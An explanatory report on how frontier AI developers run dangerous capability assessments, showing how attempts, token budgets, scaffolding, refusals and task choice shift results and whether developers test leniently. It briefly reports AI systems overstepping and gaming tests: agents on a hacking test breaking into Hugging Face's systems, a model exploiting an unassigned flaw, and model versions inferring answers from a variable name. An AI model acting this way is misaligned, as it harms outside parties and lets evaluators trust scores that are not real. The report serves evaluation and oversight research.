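# Common assessment standards as a floor against developers choosing favorable test methods

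## What is a dangerous capability assessment, and what does the developer decide?

A dangerous capability assessment is a test of whether an AI model could help cause severe harm, and a judgment about what the result implies. Companies that build the most advanced models run these assessments before release, and sometimes during training. They mainly test whether a model can carry out serious cyberattacks, do AI research with little human help, or help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Each company sets a level of ability, called the capability threshold, above which it must add safeguards or hold the model back. The company that would pay for those safeguards usually also chooses the tests, runs them and interprets the scores.

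Most of these obligations come from documents that the companies wrote themselves. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published statement of its thresholds, its tests and what it promises to do when a model crosses a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first one that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and only seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. Similar thresholds can also have different baselines. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, compares the help a model gives a would-be weapon maker with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world that has no generative AI.

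Companies also rewrite these documents. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first version tied each capability level to a set of protections and promised a pause if they were not ready in time. The company changed it substantially in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has long chapters on risk reports and their external review. Legal requirements have begun to shape the documents too, and OpenAI (2026) now publishes a separate framework explaining how its practices fit Californian and European rules.

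### One assessment from start to finish

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and published an unusually full account of how it had assessed the model. Astra was the first model the company placed at its highest danger level for hacking.

A dangerous capability assessment begins with a threat model, a description of how an AI model could contribute to a disaster. It covers who the attackers are, what stops them today, and what help would get them past it. Developers usually work out threat models with outside experts, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models. The framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands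 of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

The developer uses the threat model to set a threshold, which it states in words. OpenAI has two levels. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, and a model at the Critical level creates a danger with no precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and build, without human help, working zero-day exploits of every degree of severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, and a hardened system is one with extra defenses. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal. The wording leaves room for judgment because it gives no number for "many". OpenAI was still using these levels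 in November 2026, when it rated the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity and High in the other two areas, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

To test for a dangerous capability, testers need a task set, meaning the particular problems that the model will face. For hacking, OpenAI's staff took four public collections of problems and added two of their own. They dropped the collections they had used for earlier models because of saturation, which means that models now scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. One of the public collections, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a reason to distrust that score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different flaw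 from a later year, and broke in through that one. The staff suspected that Astra had seen much of the material in training, so they built a new set of 20 flaws that had become public after its knowledge cutoff. Astra did well on that set too, and used two zero-day flaws in the process. OpenAI made all of these choices itself, and each looks sensible.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Testers can write better prompts, supply tools, allow repeated attempts, raise the budget or train the model further. If they do too little, the score understates what the model can do, a problem called under-elicitation. OpenAI aims to match what the attacker in the threat model could extract. Its testers use the highest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. The company treats the result of any single effort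 as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model can do.

The browser test shows how much the effort put into a test can affect its result. OpenAI's experts gave Astra source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents, and watched without advising it. Astra produced its first working attack after 29 hours, so a tester with a one-day limit would have recorded a failure. That attack was on a build that turned out to lack some of the real product's defenses, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break the official release.

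Someone then has to score the attempts, and the scoring rules can change the result a lot. One common rule is pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, so a larger k can raise the score but never lower it. On ExploitBench, a flaw earns full credit if any of five attempts ends in a complete takeover. On ExploitGym, partial progress earns nothing, and an AI judge must also confirm that the model used the intended flaw.

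Refusals are a further complication, since a model with safety training may decline to answer a question that it could have answered. OpenAI therefore reports a second figure that counts every refusal as a correct answer. For the High level in biology, the four tests came out like this:

| Test | Line to cross | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
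| Fixing published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the plain scores Astra crossed two lines out of four. With refusals counted as correct, it crossed three.

The pass criterion is the rule that turns scores into the conclusion that a model has or has not reached a capability threshold. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance. In three of the four biology tests, it is roughly the score of a human expert at the 80th percentile, and in the tacit knowledge test, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would earn. These indicative thresholds do not determine the conclusion on their own, because OpenAI's panel also uses what the framework calls "holistic judgment". OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High for biology as a precaution, and added that laboratory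 studies might change the conclusion.

The thresholds for the Critical level in biology are less well supported. OpenAI had just introduced three new tests, and no human experts had taken them to provide a comparison. It set the thresholds largely through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and wrote that each was difficult to set. Astra crossed none of them. It also scored 0.528, below the threshold of 0.600, on an older test of predicting which altered virus shells will assemble properly. OpenAI concluded that Astra was not Critical for biology.

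In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical, based on both the test scores and the attacks on a browser and an operating system. Irregular, an outside security company that tested Astra, saw it solve 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for its predecessor, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A developer that wanted a lower rating could have used the lack of such an attack to argue for one.

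The last step is to decide on safeguards and release. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Independent evaluators, meaning bodies outside the company that test its models or check its tests, inform the decision, but OpenAI makes it and sets the rating. One evaluator, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, got access to the next model on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio found that one early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening, so OpenAI replaced the variant. The company has also begun to host outside assessors on its premises, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations that will examine alignment,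 safeguards and monitoring.

### What crossing a threshold costs

At the High level, OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases a model, and tighter security while it develops one. At the Critical level, it must also have the safeguards in place during development, and must halt further development until it has specified what they are. The framework allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, provided that OpenAI discloses the change publicly, overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and its protections remain stricter than the competitor's.

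OpenAI's handling of Astra gives an idea of the burden a Critical rating can place on a developer. When the company announced on August 7 that the model might be Critical, it paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a late stage of training) on its newest models and a hold on its largest planned run, which it restarted on August 28. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored work. OpenAI gave no monetary figure for these measures, describing their effect only as "great cost and delays to frontier research".

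OpenAI attributed the slowdown both to the threshold and to a break-in shortly before it, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in alone would probably have forced some of the same spending.

The rating also limited what customers could do. At launch OpenAI blocked the creation of exploits and restricted the model to defensive work such as reviewing code, with wider access to follow for trusted users, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The company also warned that its filters would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A competitor with a lower rating could make the sales OpenAI loses to these limits. Still, Astra reached the market less than four weeks after the first warning, so even the highest rating led to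 a delay and restrictions rather than a ban.

### Ruling a danger out and showing that it is present

In August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. In September, after its testers had gathered a different kind of evidence, it wrote that Astra had reached that level.

A rule-out test is meant to show that a danger is absent. It is usually easier than the real threat, or covers only one necessary part of it, so that a model that fails the test could not carry out the real threat either. The Frontier Model Forum describes several methods. A developer can show that a new model scores consistently lower than an older one it has already judged safe. It can pick a bottleneck, a skill that experts think most attackers lack, and show that the model does not supply it. Or it can have novices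 rehearse a large part of an attack, some with the model and some without, and find that the model makes no real difference. Developers choose which method to use for each model. A high score on a rule-out test removes one reason to believe the model is safe, but it does not show that the danger is real. The developer must then add safeguards as a precaution or test further.

A rule-in test is meant to show that the dangerous capability is present. Astra's attack on the official release of a hardened browser is a good example, because it is very nearly the act the threshold describes.

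The tester's choices matter more when a model fails one of these tests than when it succeeds. Once a model has broken into a browser, it hardly matters whether the testers could have pushed it harder. A failure is informative only if they pushed hard, chose tasks that represent the real threat well, and set a reasonable threshold. OpenAI's finding that Astra is not Critical for biology is this weaker kind of evidence, as is nearly every finding that lets a developer release a model without extra safeguards. Few attempts, poorly chosen tasks and a high threshold all make a finding of "no danger" more likely, and each is cheaper than the more rigorous alternative.

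A low score can also come from a bad test. OpenAI used to ask models to pick the one protein in a group of five that would bind to its target. Astra scored 0%, while its weaker predecessor had scored 7.6%. OpenAI has since retired the test, partly because some intermediate versions of the model had worked out from a software variable's name that each group had only one right answer.

Elicitation effort, the task set and the pass criterion are the three choices that most affect whether a model ends up above or below a threshold. Today they fall almost entirely within developer discretion, the part of an assessment left to the company whose model is under test. Harmonization would bring the methods of different developers or countries into line. One way to do this is a common standard, a test method or requirement that applies in the same form to several developers. For example, a standard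 could require at least ten attempts per task on a given task set, with a given pass criterion. Such a standard works as a floor if every developer must meet it and any developer may go beyond it. Would common methods set a minimum that no developer could test below? If so, which remaining choices could developers use to favor their own models?

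## How much can the choice of test method change the result?

Prescribing common test methods is only worthwhile if different methods give different results. They often differ enough to put the same model on either side of a capability threshold. Some choices change a score by less than a point and others by more than fifty. Much of the best evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models from several companies. This evidence shows how large the effects are, but not whether developers exploit them.

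### Number of attempts

The arithmetic behind pass@k is short. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on any one attempt, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about the others, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The model passes if at least one attempt succeeds, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

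A model that solves each task in a set with probability 0.2 scores about 20% with one attempt per task. If it gets ten attempts and needs only one success, it scores about 89%, because the chance of ten straight failures is 0.8^10, or about 0.11. If the pass criterion is 50%, the same model fails with one attempt per task and passes with four or more.

| Chance of solving a task on one attempt | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
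|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |

The formula can also convert a threshold into a per-attempt success rate. A model crosses a 50% threshold if it solves a task on more than about 6.7% of attempts when it gets ten tries, or more than 50% when it gets one. Two developers could therefore publish the same 50% threshold while one tolerates a per-attempt success rate more than seven times higher than the other.

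Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, reasoning that a model with a 10% success rate is probably easy to improve to a much higher one. In 2025, though, both Anthropic and OpenAI gave their models a single attempt on AI research tasks. Google DeepMind has used both approaches on its only test of AI research ability. It first reported a score of about 0.15 with one attempt, and later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Eight independent attempts would produce an increase of roughly that size.

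Both figures are valid, because the right number of attempts depends on what the attacker in the threat model can do. A hacker can see whether a break-in worked, and another try costs only money, so counting the best of many attempts is realistic. A novice trying to grow a virus may be unable to tell which of ten sets of instructions is correct, so a single-attempt score is closer to the help that person would get.

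The formula can also overstate the gain from repeated attempts. A model that always solves two tasks out of ten and never solves the other eight averages 20%, as in the example above, but its score stays at 20% after ten attempts. Most task sets fall somewhere between these two cases. Applying the formula to an average score gives the most that independent attempts could achieve, which may be far more than they do achieve.

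*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap by running six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five sets of tasks outside hacking. It compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total computing budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects, the ten attempts raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6%, while the formula would have predicted more than 99%. Part of the shortfall arose because each attempt had only a tenth of the budget, though that was still about eight times the usual allowance. The rest probably comes from questions that the models cannot answer however often they try. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the ten attempts added less than three percentage points on average, and the three newest models did worse than with one long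 attempt.

A model can also repeat the same mistake across attempts. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly within one run. On three of the five task sets, 92% to 100% of the runs that never reached a correct answer ended because the model kept giving essentially the same wrong one. A fault in the test setup, such as a missing tool, would also spoil all ten attempts.

Feedback, by contrast, increases the gain from repeated attempts, because a model told that its answer is wrong can try something else. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 9.3 points when the model was not told whether its answers were right, and 25.2 points when it was. With feedback, the formula could underestimate the gain, since later attempts are better than earlier ones.

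### Token budget

Testers usually cap the number of tokens, or pieces of words, that a model may read and write on each task. If the model reaches the cap, the attempt counts as a failure, even if the model was close to succeeding.

Until late 2025, a bigger budget did little in hacking tests except raise the cost, because most models got stuck early. AISI and Irregular, the security company that also tested Astra, checked whether this was still true by giving models up to 50 million tokens at AISI or 1,000 steps at Irregular on their private hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the usual ones. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

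AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its hypothetical example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. AISI notes that such an increase could move a model over a threshold, but warns that its samples were too small to determine exact success rates.

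The larger budgets are affordable. At the 50 million cap, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI's main set of short hacking tasks has 71 problems, so five attempts at each would cost about $3,500 in model usage. Staff time and the computers that host the tests would add to that, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of safeguards or a delayed release.

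In July AISI expressed the same effect as a time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled human would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, at 80% reliability, the best models had a time horizon in hacking of about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. For one recent model, the same increase in the cap raised the horizon from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. AI also seems to be improving faster at the higher cap, where the trend among models released over the past year was about 60% steeper.

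This happens because longer tasks need more tokens. In AISI's data, a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and serious attacks are long tasks. AISI has a simulated company network, The Last Ones, that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. No model AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

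A tenfold increase in time horizon does not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's software tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI models as those that take 30. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. AISI's jumps both start above 30 minutes, so they probably reflect a real difference in difficulty, although Fithian studied software tasks rather than hacking.

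Outside hacking the picture is mixed. McFadyen and colleagues raised budgets beyond the level that published tests typically use, and averaged the gain across models:

| Task set | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
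| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software sets gained little partly because testers already run them with large budgets. When AISI started from 1 million tokens instead, raising the budget to 10 million improved software results by about 25%. On the medical set, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, perhaps because a model that lacks a medical fact cannot work it out by trying longer and has no way to check its answer. If so, budget may matter less in tests of biological knowledge than in tests of hacking, although none of these studies tested biology.

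On AISI's hacking problems, by contrast, all ten models McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at the 50 million cap, so the measured scores are only lower bounds on what the models can achieve.

Some evidence suggests that the gains from larger token budgets are limited. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four sets of tasks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system improved across the whole range, but with shrinking returns. After a certain point, a system that could learn from its earlier work gained no faster than one that started again from scratch and kept its best result. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that two fairly small open models did best on competition mathematics with about 12,000 tokens per problem and got worse with more. But those models were reasoning toward a single answer and could not run code or test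 an exploit along the way. For the strongest models on hacking tasks, a low token cap is more likely to cause error than a high one.

### Tools and scaffolding

Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it act. It runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and keeps a record of the work so far. For its large token budgets, AISI relied on compaction, a piece of scaffolding that replaces the older part of a long record with a summary. Without something like it, a model runs out of room for the record long before it has used 50 million tokens.

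Testers can also give a model a Python interpreter or internet access, prompt it to break a task into steps, or have several copies of it criticize each other's work. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved models about as much as training them with 5 to 20 times more computation. That figure does not translate directly into points on a test.

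An older case shows more clearly how much the choice of test method can change a published score. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on part of RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and got 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the previous version, Claude 3.6 Sonnet. METR had already tested Claude 3.6 Sonnet on the same tasks and got 0.51. The gap between the two testers' scores for that model was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two versions. Anyone who compared METR's score for the old model with Anthropic's score for the new one would have concluded that Claude had become much worse at research. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but did not explain why.

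In a more extreme case, Meta tested a model on hacking tasks and concluded from the weak results that it was not dangerous. Other researchers then reran the tests with better elicitation, and the score on one group of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was still right that the model lacked dangerous hacking abilities, but its tests gave no good reason to believe this.

The size of scaffolding's effect today is uncertain. AISI could not say exactly how much of the gain from larger budgets came from its scaffolding and how much came from the models. McFadyen and colleagues used a single, deliberately simple scaffold and describe their results as a conservative lower bound. A developer with a team working on scaffolding for one model should be able to get better results.

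### Safeguards on or off

Counting refusals as failures can badly distort the results of a hacking test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to trick the model into helping with hacking, while the older and weaker GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. At the same refusal rates, a capability test that counted refusals as failures would score Astra at most 8.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol at most 41%, making the more dangerous model look safer. OpenAI designed those requests to test refusals, so the rates on an ordinary capability test would differ, but the direction of the error would be the same.

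In biology, counting refusals as correct was enough to put Astra above OpenAI's threshold on the tacit knowledge test. The higher score is an upper limit, since the model would presumably have answered some of the refused questions incorrectly.

Developers with full access to their own models can mostly avoid this problem. Avoiding it is harder for an outside evaluator, who may have access only to the public version.

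### Further training

The effect of further training is hard to quantify. AISI's comparison with 5 to 20 times more training computation covers techniques for a finished model, such as prompts and tools. A tester might uncover more by training the model further on hacking or biology, and a well-funded attacker with a copy of the model could do the same.

The closest evidence comes from AISI's tests of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the newer version was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks from start to finish. A few more weeks or months of a developer's ordinary work on a model can therefore change a test's outcome, so the date on which a developer freezes a version for testing is another choice that affects the result. The comparison is only weak evidence of how much training aimed specifically at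 the test would add.

### Task selection

The same model can look harmless or alarming depending on the problems it gets. Irregular ran Astra on several groups of hacking tasks, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these results:

| Group of tasks | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 63% | 14% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 30% | 15% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 39% | 17% |
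| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (complete attacks) | 59% | 27% |

Astra also solved 20 of 22 narrower challenges (91%) at least once. If the pass mark were 50%, it would pass on the easy tasks, the complete attacks and the narrow challenges, and fail on the rest. A developer could defend any of these groups as a reasonable test of hacking ability. Difficulty labels are not a reliable guide to which group to choose, since Astra did better on the "hard" tasks than on the "medium" ones. But Astra beat its predecessor on every group that either model could solve, so a test that only measures whether a new model is stronger than an old one depends less on which tasks the tester picks.

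The age of the tasks also matters. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of known browser flaws, but 39.0% on the version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release. The lower score is still strong, but the two tests aim to measure the same skill, and the memorization that OpenAI suspected probably explains some of the 61-point gap.

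For AI research, the important choice is between tasks that a computer can check and tasks that need judgment. METR's November 2026 update to its tests included both. Models kept improving quickly at coding and similar work, but when METR asked them to design new tests for AI models, its staff found none of the resulting tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A developer that tests only coding would rate its model closer to an automated researcher than a developer that also tests experiment design. Research needs both skills, so how much weight to give each is a judgment about what the threshold means.

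Task design can also inflate scores by letting a model cheat, for instance by obtaining the answer without doing the hacking. Before AISI publishes results from its capability tests, it has people read the transcripts to make sure that cheating has not inflated the scores.

### The December 2026 cyber range

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people, or AI models, can practice attacks. On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from its hardest one so far, called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range tests whether a model can find and exploit a way into a company network that experts have reviewed for security. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it contains no weak path for the model to discover. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Zero Energy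 took five months to build, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

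The test conditions favored the models in some ways. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models' hacking safeguards were off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though it is hard to say how much this helped. AISI still concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

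A time limit would have changed these numbers, as it would have for Astra's attack on the browser. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs, but its median time was 42.6 hours, so at least six runs took that long or longer. A tester with a one-day limit would have recorded at most five successes, or 45% instead of 100%. A budget of $400 per run would have had the same effect. Both limits sound generous, but a tester who set either one in good faith would have reported that the model fails more often than it succeeds.

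The number of attempts, however, hardly matters here. A model that succeeds every time gets the same score from one attempt as from ten. GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have kept failing with more attempts, though a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would fail ten in a row about 60% of the time.

### Which choices matter most now

For a strong model, the choice of tasks changes the result most. Irregular's scores for Astra range from 0% to 91% depending on the tasks, and none of the 2026 experiments that varied the budget or number of attempts changed a score nearly as much. Safeguards could in principle have as large an effect, but careful testers already switch them off or correct for refusals, so safeguards matter mainly when someone tests the public version.

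The token budget comes next, at least in hacking, where it changes the best models' time horizon about sevenfold. It is also becoming more important, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did. But on all five task sets that McFadyen and colleagues studied, newer models gained less than older ones from splitting a fixed budget into ten attempts. Giving each of the ten attempts a full budget can still raise a score a lot if the model succeeds only occasionally.

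All of these effects are largest for a model in the middle of the scale, where a threshold is also hardest to judge. Astra missed the threshold on OpenAI's test of fixing published lab protocols by 12.6 points. In other subjects, a larger token budget alone has raised scores by about 12 points on average. It might have done nothing on this biology test, as it did little on HealthBench, but a tester's choices can be enough to close a gap of that size.

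## Do developers choose methods that keep models below thresholds?

People who suspect developers of testing their models gently are usually making three claims that need different evidence: developers gain from low scores, their tests understate what the models can do, and they understate it on purpose. Developers clearly have a motive. Understatement is well documented for 2025 and harder to judge for 2026. There is almost no direct evidence on whether developers do this on purpose.

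### The motive

A rating below the threshold saves a developer money and time. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra led to paused work, extra monitoring and blocked features. A rival that rated a similar model one level lower would have avoided most of these measures.

The ability to do AI research is both dangerous and the capability AI companies most want. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) examines Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. He concludes that the company's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A company in that position has little reason to conclude quickly that its models have become dangerously good at research.

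Developers also have reasons not to choose favorable methods. A developer that cleared a model later used in an attack could expect lawsuits and a ruined reputation. California can also fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is small for a company like Anthropic, which has about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz.

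Almost every company that tests its own products has a motive to choose favorable methods, but the motive alone does not show that anyone acted on it.

### Verdicts without stated reasons

In 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results for their main models and usually concluded that the model was not too dangerous. They seldom explained how the scores supported that conclusion.

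OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and such help would have crossed its High threshold. Its o3 model was close to saturating one of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, and it matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why a model with those scores fell short of the threshold, or what score would have led it to a different conclusion. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests but gave no human scores, so readers could not tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert, or safe even if it was stronger.

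The hacking results had the same gap. OpenAI argued that its models did not do well enough on professional-level "capture the flag" problems, puzzles in which a hacker has to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Yet its Deep Research system solved 70% of them, and OpenAI had not said what percentage would be too high. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 solved the one easy network challenge and one of the three medium ones. For three simulated networks that were more realistic, it reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than an older model, which had already passed two of them.

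The conclusions may still have been right. Google DeepMind's hacking scores, for example, were low enough to make its conclusion plausible even without a stated threshold. But a developer that has not published its pass criterion can choose one after seeing the scores without anyone outside the company knowing.

Developers also stop relying on tests after models do well on them. Anthropic wrote that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had saturated the company's version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, and that the test could no longer rule out danger. It did not repeat this for the Claude 4 models and reported only that they were below the threshold. Retiring a saturated test makes sense if it is used to compare models. But when a test is meant to rule out a danger, a high score removes one of the developer's reasons for calling the model safe, and a harder test does not restore that reason. However,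 OpenAI also retired a protein test on which Astra scored 0%, a result that would have helped the company.

Better evidence of actual under-elicitation comes from cases where someone measured the same model twice. Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.6 Sonnet, Meta's hacking tests and Google DeepMind's single-attempt score all came out far below a later or outside measurement. Critics picked these cases because they were striking, so the cases do not show how often under-elicitation happens.

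### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company's own framework could limit this freedom by fixing thresholds and methods in advance. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have scored 54%.

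The criteria fall into four groups, and the one on risk analysis is the most relevant here because it covers thresholds and how companies measure against them. The median score in that group was 17%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would still have scored only 39%, the lowest such figure for any group. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and companies often used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Most used phrases such as "may consider" even for steps as large as pausing development. Some commitments had weakened between versions, and without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders could not easily tell whether a company was correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment.

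The scores reflect what companies wrote down, which may differ from how they test. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that they checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. The criteria are also demanding, since they come from industries with decades of practice. Still, the study shows that little in these documents would have stopped a developer from choosing a favorable method.

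### How the 2026 reports compare

OpenAI answered part of this criticism in its account of Astra, which gave a cutoff for each biology test and explained where most of the cutoffs came from. The final rating still depends on a panel's judgment.

Anthropic has become more open about changes to its rules. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists what the company had changed since the previous report, including its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Stelling and colleagues had found roughly this kind of list missing, though it does not show whether the changes were improvements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the new wording on AI research harder to parse but fine. He was more worried about the weapons threshold, which now considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts.

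Saturation has become a more serious problem. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work, and its conclusion on automated AI research rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR's original review (2026) had criticized the survey for its small sample and coarse answer options, and because earlier METR research had shown that people give poorly calibrated answers to similar questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion of "very low" risk if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

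### Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration

After its tests of research ability saturated, Anthropic turned to measuring the speed of its own progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the threshold in the policy that took effect in July. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects its models to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the speed-up is plausibly due to AI doing the research rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

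In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a fuller, unpublished version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differ. In the unpublished version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

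In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

This is the best-documented understatement of 2026, because someone outside Anthropic could compare what the company published with what it wrote privately. Anthropic published only the reassuring side of a borderline figure. However, the case shows selective presentation rather than a manipulated test. The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, and the company itself gave METR the version that included its doubts.

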